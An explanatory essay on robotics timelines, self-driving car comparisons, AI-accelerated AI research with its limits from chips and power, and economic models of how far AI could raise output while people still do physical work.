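Robots at work could produce far more recordings than are collected now. In late 2025, Generalist was collecting just over 10,000 hours of recordings a week. A thousand robots that each worked 20 hours a day would produce 140,000 hours a week. A million would need about six weeks to produce 100,000 years of recordings, which is the amount robots lack by Goldberg's measure. But nobody will buy a million robots until they are useful, and many of the recordings would show the same few movements.

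For this reason, Levine wants robots to do jobs that are slightly too hard for them. In the interview *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), he discusses how to choose such jobs, borrowing the idea from child psychology that children learn best from tasks they know how to begin but can't yet do well. Homes offer plenty of variety, but robots must first be safe and capable enough to work there. They could start working in factories sooner, but they would learn less there.

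The loop had barely started by May 2026. Levine described Physical Intelligence's deployments as experiments, such as a robot that folded boxes for a chocolate factory across the street and another that made coffee in the office. In the company's 13-hour espresso test, the robot could make drinks and wipe up spilled grounds, but a person updated its instructions about every five minutes and had to tell it when to clean up.

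Patel pointed out that millions of people already use language models, yet the models don't automatically learn every job from them. Levine answered that developers do study how people use the models and improve them accordingly, and that a robot's mistakes are easier to spot. Anyone can see a badly folded shirt, but a chatbot user may never discover that an answer was wrong. Levine's next milestone is a robot that enters a new place, learns from its own work there and becomes reliable enough to be useful, instead of staying at a success rate of around 50%.

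### Levine's forecast

In the September 2025 interview, Patel asked when a robot would be able to run a house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine had in mind a robot that someone could tell once about their mealtimes, laundry day and shopping habits, and then leave to work for six months or a year. He preferred to predict when the feedback loop would start, and hoped that a robot would be doing something people really wanted within one or two years. Patel pressed him for a housekeeper date, narrowing the range until Levine agreed that five years was "a good median", which means an even chance by about 2030.

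Patel inferred that such robots could also do most manual work, but Levine declined to estimate what share of physical labour robots would do by 2030. He expected them to take on larger parts of jobs gradually while working with people. His forecast for 2030 is therefore about what a robot could do in a house, not when robots will replace manual workers.

Levine expects faster progress partly because robots no longer have to learn everything from scratch. A model trained on text and pictures can already recognise household objects and infer that a wet floor is slippery. He also expects robots to combine old skills in new ways. One robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts put one back and folded the other, which surprised the researchers. When Levine retold the story in 2026, he added that they could trace this behaviour to something in the training data, which makes it weaker evidence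 of a new ability than it first seemed.

His later statements are similar but less exact. In 2026 he told The Peterman Post that the feedback loop could start that year or the next in predictable workplaces. In less predictable places, such as homes, it could start a few years later, probably within a decade. He thought the main difficulty was shifting from movement to judgment. In a recent test, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor and then put it away without washing it again. Levine told Heater that advances in language models should help with such problems because other AI systems face similar ones.

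Levine told The Peterman Post that reliability was the problem most likely to prove him wrong. People can keep correcting a chatbot until they get what they need, but a robot that needs the same attention saves little work. He hopes that learning from trial and error will raise success rates from 95% to nearly 100%, but accepts that nobody has solved this yet.

Levine knows the technology unusually well, but his company, Physical Intelligence, also benefits when investors share his optimism. In October 2026 it was discussing a valuation of $20 billion, more than three times its 2025 valuation of $5.6 billion. Generalist's scaling results also help it attract customers for GEN-1. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Brooks and Goldberg both co-founded companies that take a more conventional approach to robotics. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to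 trust blind tests and published failure rates more than anyone's forecast.

We can already check some optimists' predictions. In *The One Nine Thesis*, jacobrintamaki argued that robots could handle objects at human speed and with 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, Figure's robot had reached 56% reliability on three household tasks, and it worked slowly. Several robots have passed 90% on particular tasks, but none has shown comparable reliability across manual work in general.

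### What can self-driving cars tell us?

Patel's main worry was that robots would repeat the history of self-driving cars, with an impressive demonstration in five years and another ten years before the technology was widely useful. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015, the project's leader hoped the cars would be ready in about five years, soon enough that his son would never need a driving licence. The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

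Self-driving cars still need some help from people. Remote staff can advise a car that meets something confusing, although the car does the driving. The amount of help each machine needs limits how many one person can support. If each car needed one minute of advice an hour, one person could in principle support 60 cars, but only three household robots that each needed 20 minutes an hour.

Levine points to Waymo in reply to people who say that useful robots will always be a few years away. Critics used to say the same about self-driving cars, and now anyone in San Francisco can ride in one. He argues that robots might take less time than self-driving cars did. In 2009, engineers could build a car that drove well in a demonstration, but it couldn't reliably recognise what was around it in unfamiliar situations. Today's robots start with much better vision and some common sense. They also run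 much simpler software, since one trained model can do work that once required many separate programs.

Robots' mistakes are also usually less serious than those of self-driving cars. Levine notes that parents might let a child wash the dishes alone, but nobody would let a five-year-old learn to drive that way. A robot that drops a spoon can pick it up and learn from the mistake, while a car may be unable to recover from one. This argument works well for folding laundry in an empty room but not for lifting a patient out of bed.

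Sceptics can use the same history to argue for a longer wait. Driving is a single job, mostly navigation, while a housekeeper does hundreds of jobs and handles objects all day. Levine himself accepts that manipulation is in some ways a much harder problem. Car companies could also collect data more easily, because people were already driving cars and could record as they went, whereas nobody was already using household robots.

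Both sides agree that rare events cause much of the delay. In the 1990s, some engineers hoped to avoid the hard parts of driving by putting magnetic sensors along motorways. Levine says this might have worked 99% of the time, but a piece of rubbish or a person in the road could make it fail. He concludes that developers should build robots that can handle messy real-world conditions from the start. Sceptics would add that the last 1% took years even for a company that tried this approach.

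The comparison with self-driving cars gives very different dates depending on which stage of the cars' development robots have reached. If robots in 2025 were where self-driving cars were in 2009, and progressed at the same pace, they would reach the equivalent of Waymo's first public service in about 2036. Levine's date of 2030 requires progress about twice as fast. Better vision, simpler software and less serious mistakes make that plausible, but robots have far more to learn than cars did.

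Waymo's record gives sceptics a stronger argument about how quickly robots will spread. Six years after the first public service, Waymo operates in 11 cities, so most people can't take one of its taxis. A household robot would not need a new map for every city. But most homes would need their own robot, while one taxi can serve dozens of passengers a day.

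## Can AI keep improving without robots?

Useful household robots may be a few years away or more than ten. AI could improve quickly in the meantime, as long as neither general intelligence nor AI research depends on robots.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Long before he criticised humanoids, Brooks (1990) argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that intelligence needs a body. His "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system must connect its picture of the world to the world itself through sensors and actuators. On this view, typing text in and reading text out would not be enough.

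Most AI programs of the time manipulated symbols, such as the words for a monkey, a box and some bananas, and only the programmer knew what the symbols meant. Brooks thought a machine should keep sensing the world instead of relying on a description of it. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, went into people's offices and took empty drink cans from their desks. Its arm began to search when its wheels stopped, and its hand closed when something came between its fingers, without any part of the robot signaling to another that it had found a can.

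Like Moravec, Brooks appealed to evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to the first fish, but people invented writing less than 5,000 years ago. He concluded that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can sense its surroundings and move through them. He recognised that an opponent could argue instead that evolution sped up once animals had symbols, so perhaps AI researchers could start with symbols and skip the rest. Brooks answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was a fair point about robots, but it didn't show that a machine has to be a robot to reason.

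The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents in real software, such as operating systems and databases. Experiments there would be cheaper and would avoid many difficult side issues. Today's coding agents work in this kind of environment.

Brooks accepted that evidence would have to settle the question, and language models have since provided a lot of it. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, he conceded that these models succeeded without the grounding that everyone had expected them to need. Even Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that a machine should roam the countryside if it was to find things out for itself. Brooks says the success of the new methods was "head spinning" for most researchers, including him.

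Many people still hold the view, described by the technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2026), that true intelligence emerges from interaction with the physical world. Its defenders can point out that language models learned from text by people who had bodies. Someone who writes that a suitcase is heavy has probably lifted one, so a model may pick up some of that experience second-hand. But if so, AI developers don't need robots to collect that experience again, because people have already written it down.

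AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are strong evidence that this second-hand knowledge can support deep thinking. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted in December, the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since a proof requires no contact with the physical world. These results are weak evidence about whether AI without a body could learn how tightly to hold a glass. But AI research is much more like mathematics and programming than like handling glasses, so a lack of physical experience is unlikely to hold it back much.

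### Where physical work enters AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own work, uses Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Build" refers to code and data sets, and only "run" includes hardware. The table adds the industries that supply the chips and electricity.

| Part of the process | Work on a computer | Work by hand |
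|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Study earlier results and choose what to try | None |
| Code | Write and debug the training software | None |
| Experiments | Start, monitor and analyse training runs | Replace failed parts |
| Chips | Design circuits and plan production | Build factories; install and service their machines |
| Power | Plan and control the supply | Build and maintain power stations and lines |
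| Data centres | Design buildings and networks | Lay cables; install cooling and servers; repair them |

A better training method is software, so once it works, a company can copy it to all its chips without manufacturing anything. Testing it takes a lot of computation, but the chips are already in place, and a researcher or an AI system can use them remotely.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an early 2026 project in which AI agents researched whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing only as well as the weak model, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

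People chose the problem and how to score it, and the method did not work as well on full-scale models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and a robot would not have helped them.

### When does AI research speed itself up?

If AI could do all of this research, better software might start an intelligence explosion even with a fixed supply of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of computation can do. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for further improvements. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

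Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software efficiency doubles some number of times, called r. Progress speeds up if r is greater than 1 and a shortage of computing power does not hold the research back.

Suppose the first doubling of total effort takes a year. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the AI workforce is now 2ʳ times as large. Each doubling of effort therefore takes

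2 / 2ʳ = 2¹⁻ʳ

times as long as the one before.

- If r is 2, the workforce quadruples each time. The second doubling of effort takes six months and the third takes three. After 21 months, software is 64 times as efficient as at the start.
- If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41% each time. The second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes 24. After 53 months, software is less than three times as efficient.

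Taken literally, the first example implies infinite progress within two years. In reality, software would approach its maximum efficiency, or the researchers would run short of chips. So r > 1 means that progress would speed up at first, but it doesn't determine how far progress would go.

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put r at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of effort would take about 87% as long as the last, so progress would speed up gradually. Values in the lower part of the range would mean no explosion. The estimate is imprecise because the number of researchers and the supply of chips have grown together, making it hard to tell how much each contributed.

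### How much of the research does AI already do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a six-level scale.

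Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. One weakness of the method is that Claude itself did the rating.

The share of research tasks that AI does also isn't a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller if people spend a lot of time supervising it.

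OpenAI reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the people did. But people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. These weaknesses are in software work, so better robots would not fix them.

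The evaluation group METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was a combined benchmark score that had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, although the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

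METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this estimate. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

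This is fairly good evidence that AI can speed up AI research without robots. It doesn't show that r is greater than 1, because useful new tools could raise the pace just once. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, and a single year of faster progress isn't enough to show that.

### Will chips hold the research back?

The most serious objection is that AI researchers can't get far without testing their ideas on chips, which come from factories that take people years to build. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

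One episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra-class models, and the computing power used for one kind of training on them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly used about 85% of the freed capacity to train other models, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting.

If chips are scarce, AI progress speeds up less than researchers do. In a March 2026 poll, the median respondent on Anthropic's research teams estimated that they could produce four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, and estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress.

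Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough to double overall progress, and suggests that a fortyfold speed-up would do much more. The gap between 5 and 40 shows how little people agree about what faster labour can achieve if the supply of chips doesn't speed up too.

A shortage of chips also makes an intelligence explosion harder to start. Suppose that, with a fixed number of chips, each doubling of the AI workforce adds only 0.4 of a doubling to the rate of useful research. Progress then speeds up only if

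0.4 × r > 1

so r has to be greater than 2.5. The earlier example, with r equal to 2, would slow down instead of exploding.

AI can help researchers get more out of the chips they have. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Gains this large are unlikely in a company's main training code, which experts have already worked hard to improve. But even doubling that code's speed would let the same chips run twice as many experiments.

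The supply of chips is also growing quickly, even though people make them with conventional machinery rather than general-purpose robots. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, October 2026). Three more years at that rate would make the computing power sold each quarter nearly 16 times as large.

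So far, chips don't seem to have stopped research from speeding up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Chips could become the main limit soon after that if AI labour keeps growing much faster than the chip supply. The work done by OpenAI's agents more than tripled relative to human work between June and mid-August. At the rate Epoch AI gives, quarterly chip sales would grow by only about a fifth in that time. Once extra agents spend most of their time waiting for chips, adding more achieves little. AI would still improve, but how fast would depend largely on the growth of computing power.

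That growth can't continue at its present rate for long, and it has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Suppose the chips added this year need 10 gigawatts of power, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. The chips added in 2031 alone would then need about 180 gigawatts, more than a third of the electricity the United States uses on average. Builders and power companies would probably fall behind before then, so construction could become the main limit by around 2030. Robots would then speed up AI research if they could build chip factories and power stations faster than people can.

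## How far could the economy change with human hands and machine minds?

Suppose AI could do any job a person can do at a computer, but robots stayed about as capable as they are in late 2026. Accounting, programming and planning would cost almost nothing, but people would still lay bricks, lift patients and mend pipes. How rich such an economy could become depends mainly on how much of its work is physical and how far cheap mental work can make up for a shortage of physical labor.

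### How much work is physical?

Estimates vary because researchers count different things, such as tasks, jobs or wages. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to sort the job tasks in a US government database. GPT-4o labelled 34% of them as remote, meaning that someone could do them from home with a computer and an internet connection. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had earlier found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages.

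The two figures look similar but are hard to reconcile, because most jobs mix both kinds of task. GPT-4o labeled all five of the most important tasks as remote in only 13% of occupations. One likely reason for the mismatch is that Dingel and Neiman wanted to know which jobs could continue from home during a pandemic, when people accept a lower standard. For example, a doctor can see patients by video in an emergency but may give worse care.

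Much of the remaining work requires someone to be present but involves little manual skill. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, count classroom teaching and courtroom advocacy as physical work, though both consist mostly of thinking and talking. By their figures, manual occupations account for 44% of US employment but 30% of earnings. A general-purpose robot could take over much of the manual work, but schools and courts might still want a person.

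### Weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". His main example, recounted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), is the space shuttle Challenger. It exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better engines would not have prevented this.

Computers show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor computing changed that rate for long.

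If physical work is a weak link, extra intelligence eventually stops being worth its cost. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which everyone already has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision, so another AI chip would earn less than it cost to make.

### A formula for the limit

Economists often describe such limits with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

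Y = [aC^ρ + (1 − a)P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, C is cognitive input and P is physical input. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the share of total pay that goes to cognitive input at the start, when C and P both equal 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

When σ is close to 0, the two inputs have to come in fixed proportions, like the hours of planning and manual work in the house-building example. When σ is below 1, some replacement is possible, but unlimited thinking still produces limited output. When σ is 1 or more, unlimited thinking produces unlimited output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes

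Y = C^a × P^(1 − a)

Suppose the weights are equal, so a is 0.5, and AI raises C from 1 to 100 while P stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98

or about twice its starting level. Raising C from 100 to infinity would only bring it to 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of 100, or 10.

Now suppose that enough office workers take manual jobs to double P. The table shows output in both cases, rounded.

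| σ | Output when C = 100 and P = 1 | Output when C = 100 and P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 |

The extra manual workers roughly double output when σ is low, but they raise it by less than a tenth when σ is 2, because abundant thinking has already replaced most of the need for them. The effect of robots would depend on σ in the same way, since they would also raise P.

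### From a fifth richer to ten times richer

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to the whole US economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and the paper assumes that half of that pays for cognitive tasks. If AI did those tasks in unlimited quantities, a third of the economy would have infinite productivity. GDP would rise by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3, their preferred value, by 50% if σ were 0.5, and to 3.4 times its starting level if σ were 0.75.

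Epoch AI's remote-work analysis gives much larger figures. It assumes that 34% of work is remote, that AI multiplies the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers, and that half of the people displaced move into other work. GDP then roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. If these changes took a decade, average growth would exceed 7% a year in the first case and 25% in the second. The analysis treats the doubling as pessimistic and a tenfold expansion as probable.

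The two sets of results differ partly because Jones and Tonetti leave the displaced workers out of their calculation. In the formula, with σ at 0.5 and 34% of work automated, output rises by about 52% if none of the displaced workers finds another job. If half of them move into physical work, the physical workforce grows by 26% and output rises by 91%, close to Epoch AI's doubling. Even with Jones and Tonetti's lower σ of 0.3, the same shift would raise output by about 50%.

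The rest of the difference comes from σ. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) likewise traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to whether weak links seriously constrain growth.

### What is the evidence on substitution?

Nobody has directly measured σ between cognitive and physical work, as Kording and Marinescu acknowledge. Researchers borrow estimates from other pairs of inputs, and their choice of pair largely determines the answer.

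The low values come from studies of how easily machinery and other capital can replace labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that found an average elasticity of 0.3, and newer studies that found values between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, because some of the measured flexibility comes from firms handing whole tasks over to machines. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, a figure for American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The analogy is loose because factory workers also work with their hands.

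Jones and Tonetti have better evidence from computers. In the late 1990s, payments for the use of computers and related technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of American business income. They have since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers became far more powerful and spread almost everywhere. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it. But those computers could do only a small part of cognitive work, so they may be a poor guide to AI that can do all of it.

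The high values rely heavily on data from the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, but GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from millions of people stopping work altogether. Epoch AI fitted the formula to such data and got a σ of 12.9, though it warns against trusting the exact number. In *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences*, Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2021) put the elasticity between working at home and at the office at about 5.

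These figures mostly show that an accountant can do the same job in a kitchen as in an office. They are weak evidence on whether more accounting can replace bricklaying, because people still stocked shops, drove lorries and nursed the sick during the pandemic. Epoch AI acknowledges that many office jobs may have been suitable for remote work all along, but replies that AI could then automate more jobs, so the gain would still be large. That is a fair reply about the share of work that can be done remotely, but it gives no reason to expect a σ above 1. GDP may also have missed a fall in quality. Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that pupils did significantly worse in school districts that taught online.

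Epoch AI's other comparison is between skilled and unskilled workers. In *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2024) corrected published estimates for these biases and found an average elasticity of 4, with a lower bound of 2. But another version of the paper, *The Elasticity of Substitution between Skilled and Unskilled Labor*, puts the American figure at 0.6 to 0.9. Results that change this much can't settle the question. Skill is also a poor stand-in for thinking, because a surgeon is highly skilled but works by hand, while a call-centre worker may have little training but work remotely.

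A σ below 1 therefore seems more likely, at least at first, so a gain of 50% to 100% would be more plausible than a tenfold one. Over time, σ could rise as firms find ways to use more thinking and less labour. For example, builders might adopt designs that need fewer hours on site, and hospitals might prevent illnesses that now require nursing. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) has a single, fixed parameter for how well AI and human labour complement each other, and its documentation calls this "quite simplified".

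People also want to replace physical goods with digital ones only up to a point. "We kind of need actual stuff," Kording told Penn Today in *How might AI shape future work wages jobs*.

### Can growth continue after the first jump?

If σ stays below 1, then once thinking is abundant, output can grow only about as fast as physical input. Better ordinary machines can keep raising that input without general-purpose robots. For example, an AI might design a faster excavator or a factory that produces whole bathrooms, so that fewer workers could build each house.

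Much of past productivity growth came from giving machines new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, at least 87% of American productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's figures for how quickly machines took over tasks. When the economists halved those figures, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

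Their formula also shows how much the last few tasks can matter. If machines did 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and people did the other 5%, output would rise by a factor of

20^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is only about 3.6 if σ is 0.3, and 20 if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. A general-purpose robot could do both, if anyone can build one that people trust.

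Growth could be much faster if the weak links disappeared quickly. In one scenario, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in that scenario, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Both forecasts involve automating physical work as well as thinking, so they don't describe what an economy could achieve if people still did the physical work.

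### What could AI-directed workers add?

Besides the extra physical labour from people who change jobs, AI could raise what each worker produces. Suppose a novice has to replace a pump. A phone on the worker's chest films the job, and an AI points out which valve to close, detects a seal fitted backwards and checks the finished work. Other copies of the AI order the parts, send the van and plan the next visit. A headset could show the same instructions while leaving both hands free. None of this requires better robots, and many workers already own a suitable phone.

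Forethought guesses that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for additional manual workers to get 12, which it rounds to about 10. None of these factors comes from an experiment in which AI directed people at work.

The first factor reflects the gap between average workers and the best. Within a firm, the best produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and pay for American labourers ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. Part of this gap comes from knowing what to do next, which an AI can supply through an earpiece. The rest comes from strength, stamina and manual skill. An AI can tell a novice welder to slow down, but the novice still needs practice to make a reliable weld. In some jobs a conveyor belt sets the pace, or workers have to wait for concrete to harden.

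Forethought bases the factor for organisations on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. However, some top firms may have newer machines, better sites or more valuable brands, which an AI manager can't give to everyone else. They may also have better workers, in which case Forethought counts the same advantage twice. Combining the tenfold figure with the substitution formula risks another double count, because better planning is a large part of what additional cognitive input provides.

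If manual occupations employ 44% of workers, doubling the manual workforce would require about four-fifths of all other workers to switch. If only half of them switched, the manual workforce would grow by 64%. Many would need months or years of training, and some would be too old or unwell for the work. The new workers would also need tools and vehicles, and would have to share existing ones until factories made more. According to Kording and Marinescu, capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. At that rate, it takes about 20 years to double.

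Pay would affect how willingly people moved into physical jobs. 80,000 Hours expects wages to rise at first in manual jobs that AI can't do. Wages also rise at first in Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, but later fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. People might then move only because they had no alternative, which could provoke strong opposition to the arrangement.

Workers would also have to accept cameras and microphones that record them all day, and so would nearby patients and homeowners. Unions could refuse the recording, and privacy laws could forbid it. Licensing rules might prevent an unqualified person from wiring a house even with perfect instructions, and courts would have to decide who was responsible if those instructions caused a fire. Forethought itself expects that regulation and people's ability to adapt will determine how quickly AI direction spreads.

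A tenfold gain is therefore better treated as an optimistic limit. If each of the three factors delivered half its hoped-for increase, they would multiply physical output by 1.5, 2 and 1.5, for a total of 4.5 times. That would still be an enormous change, and parts of it could arrive faster than a new generation of robots. But it would happen only once, and further growth would depend on better machines and, eventually, fully automated factories.

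### Science and the laboratory

A scientific discovery can be worth far more than the labour that produced it, so a small number of skilled workers could matter a great deal if AI told them which experiments to run. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world has about 10 million scientists and imagines hundreds of millions of AI researchers joining them. In biology, many of these AI researchers would soon have to wait for laboratory results.

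If an AI designed 1,000 proteins that might block a virus, the designs would only be files until someone made and tested the proteins. Machines can already make the DNA for each design. Laboratory staff or a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured drops between small wells, can put the DNA into bacteria. The bacteria need time to grow and produce the protein. Someone then has to purify it and load it into an instrument that measures whether it sticks to the virus.

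Each of these machines does a narrow job with standard containers, so it doesn't need general manual skill. People mostly fill the machines, carry samples between them and deal with surprises, such as a blocked tube or a protein that forms clumps. A laboratory can reduce this work by placing the machines along a track and using a simple arm to pass containers between them. The same approach lets robots pick goods in a warehouse designed around them.

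Suppose that, before AI, each round of the project takes 28 days. Scientists spend 14 days designing proteins, staff spend 10 days handling the samples, and the bacteria need 4 days to grow. If AI designs the proteins in an hour, the round takes about 14 days. If specialised machines also reduce the handling to 2 days, it takes about 6 days. A perfect general-purpose robot could save at most another 2 days, because the bacteria would grow no faster. In this example, AI and specialised machines save most of the time.

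AI could also reduce the number of experiments each project needs by learning more from each result. If projects needed a tenth as many experiments, the same staff could support ten times as many projects. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, already saves researchers from making many difficult measurements. Scientists who no longer had to write grant applications and analyse data could spend more time in the laboratory, under AI direction if necessary.

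Specialised machines help less when the work keeps changing. Operating on a mouse, repairing a one-off detector or collecting rocks on a mountainside requires people or much more adaptable robots. Even adaptable robots wouldn't shorten some delays. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts the outcome. Robots would therefore speed up some sciences far more than others.

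### Which transformations could happen without capable robots?

AI could count as transformative under the usual definition without general-purpose robots or much extra GDP growth if it shifted military power through cyberattacks or greatly sped up science. Conversable Economist suggests that gains in health might matter more to people than gains in output. Decades more of healthy life would be transformative even if growth stayed close to 2%.

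AI could meet Karnofsky's criterion of doing scientists' work unaided for some technologies, such as software and cryptography. For drug development, it would need laboratories that ran without people, and specialised machines might be enough for some of those laboratories.

A definition based on income is harder to satisfy. At 2% a year, an economy takes 35 years to double and about 116 years to grow tenfold. Doubling output within a decade would therefore fit 35 years of ordinary growth into ten. That would be extraordinary, but much smaller than the total effect of industrialisation. American income per person has risen roughly twentyfold in the past 150 years. Human hands and machine minds could come close to that increase only if thinking easily replaced physical work, or if AI directing human workers achieved most of what Forethought hopes.

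The strictest economic definitions require growth to stay very fast, often at 30% a year or more. At 30%, output doubles about every 2.6 years. AI-directed workers might deliver the first one or two doublings, but the number of workers can't keep pace after that. Unless σ is well above 1, machines would have to do most physical work, whether as general-purpose robots or as a very large range of specialised ones.

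## After superhuman AI, how soon could capable robots be numerous?

Teleoperators control robots remotely from computers, so AI that could do any computer job could do theirs. Robots would then become more capable without any change to their bodies. How soon machines took over most physical work would depend on what those bodies can do and how fast factories can make them.

### Could AI simply pilot the robots?

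A reader of Inference Magazine's essay on robotics argued that AI that had been through an intelligence explosion could quickly learn to control unfamiliar robots. People learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, and the AI should manage at least as well. Any robot could then do whatever it can already do with a skilled human operator. Developers wouldn't have to record hundreds of demonstrations of each task, because the AI would work out what to do. Once one copy of the AI had practised on a new type of robot, the other copies could use what it had learned.

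General-purpose models such as GPT-6 have begun to work this way. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can choose the gripper's exact positions without a separate robot model to produce the movements. With a cheap robot arm and some brushes, Astra painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge by its fifth attempt.

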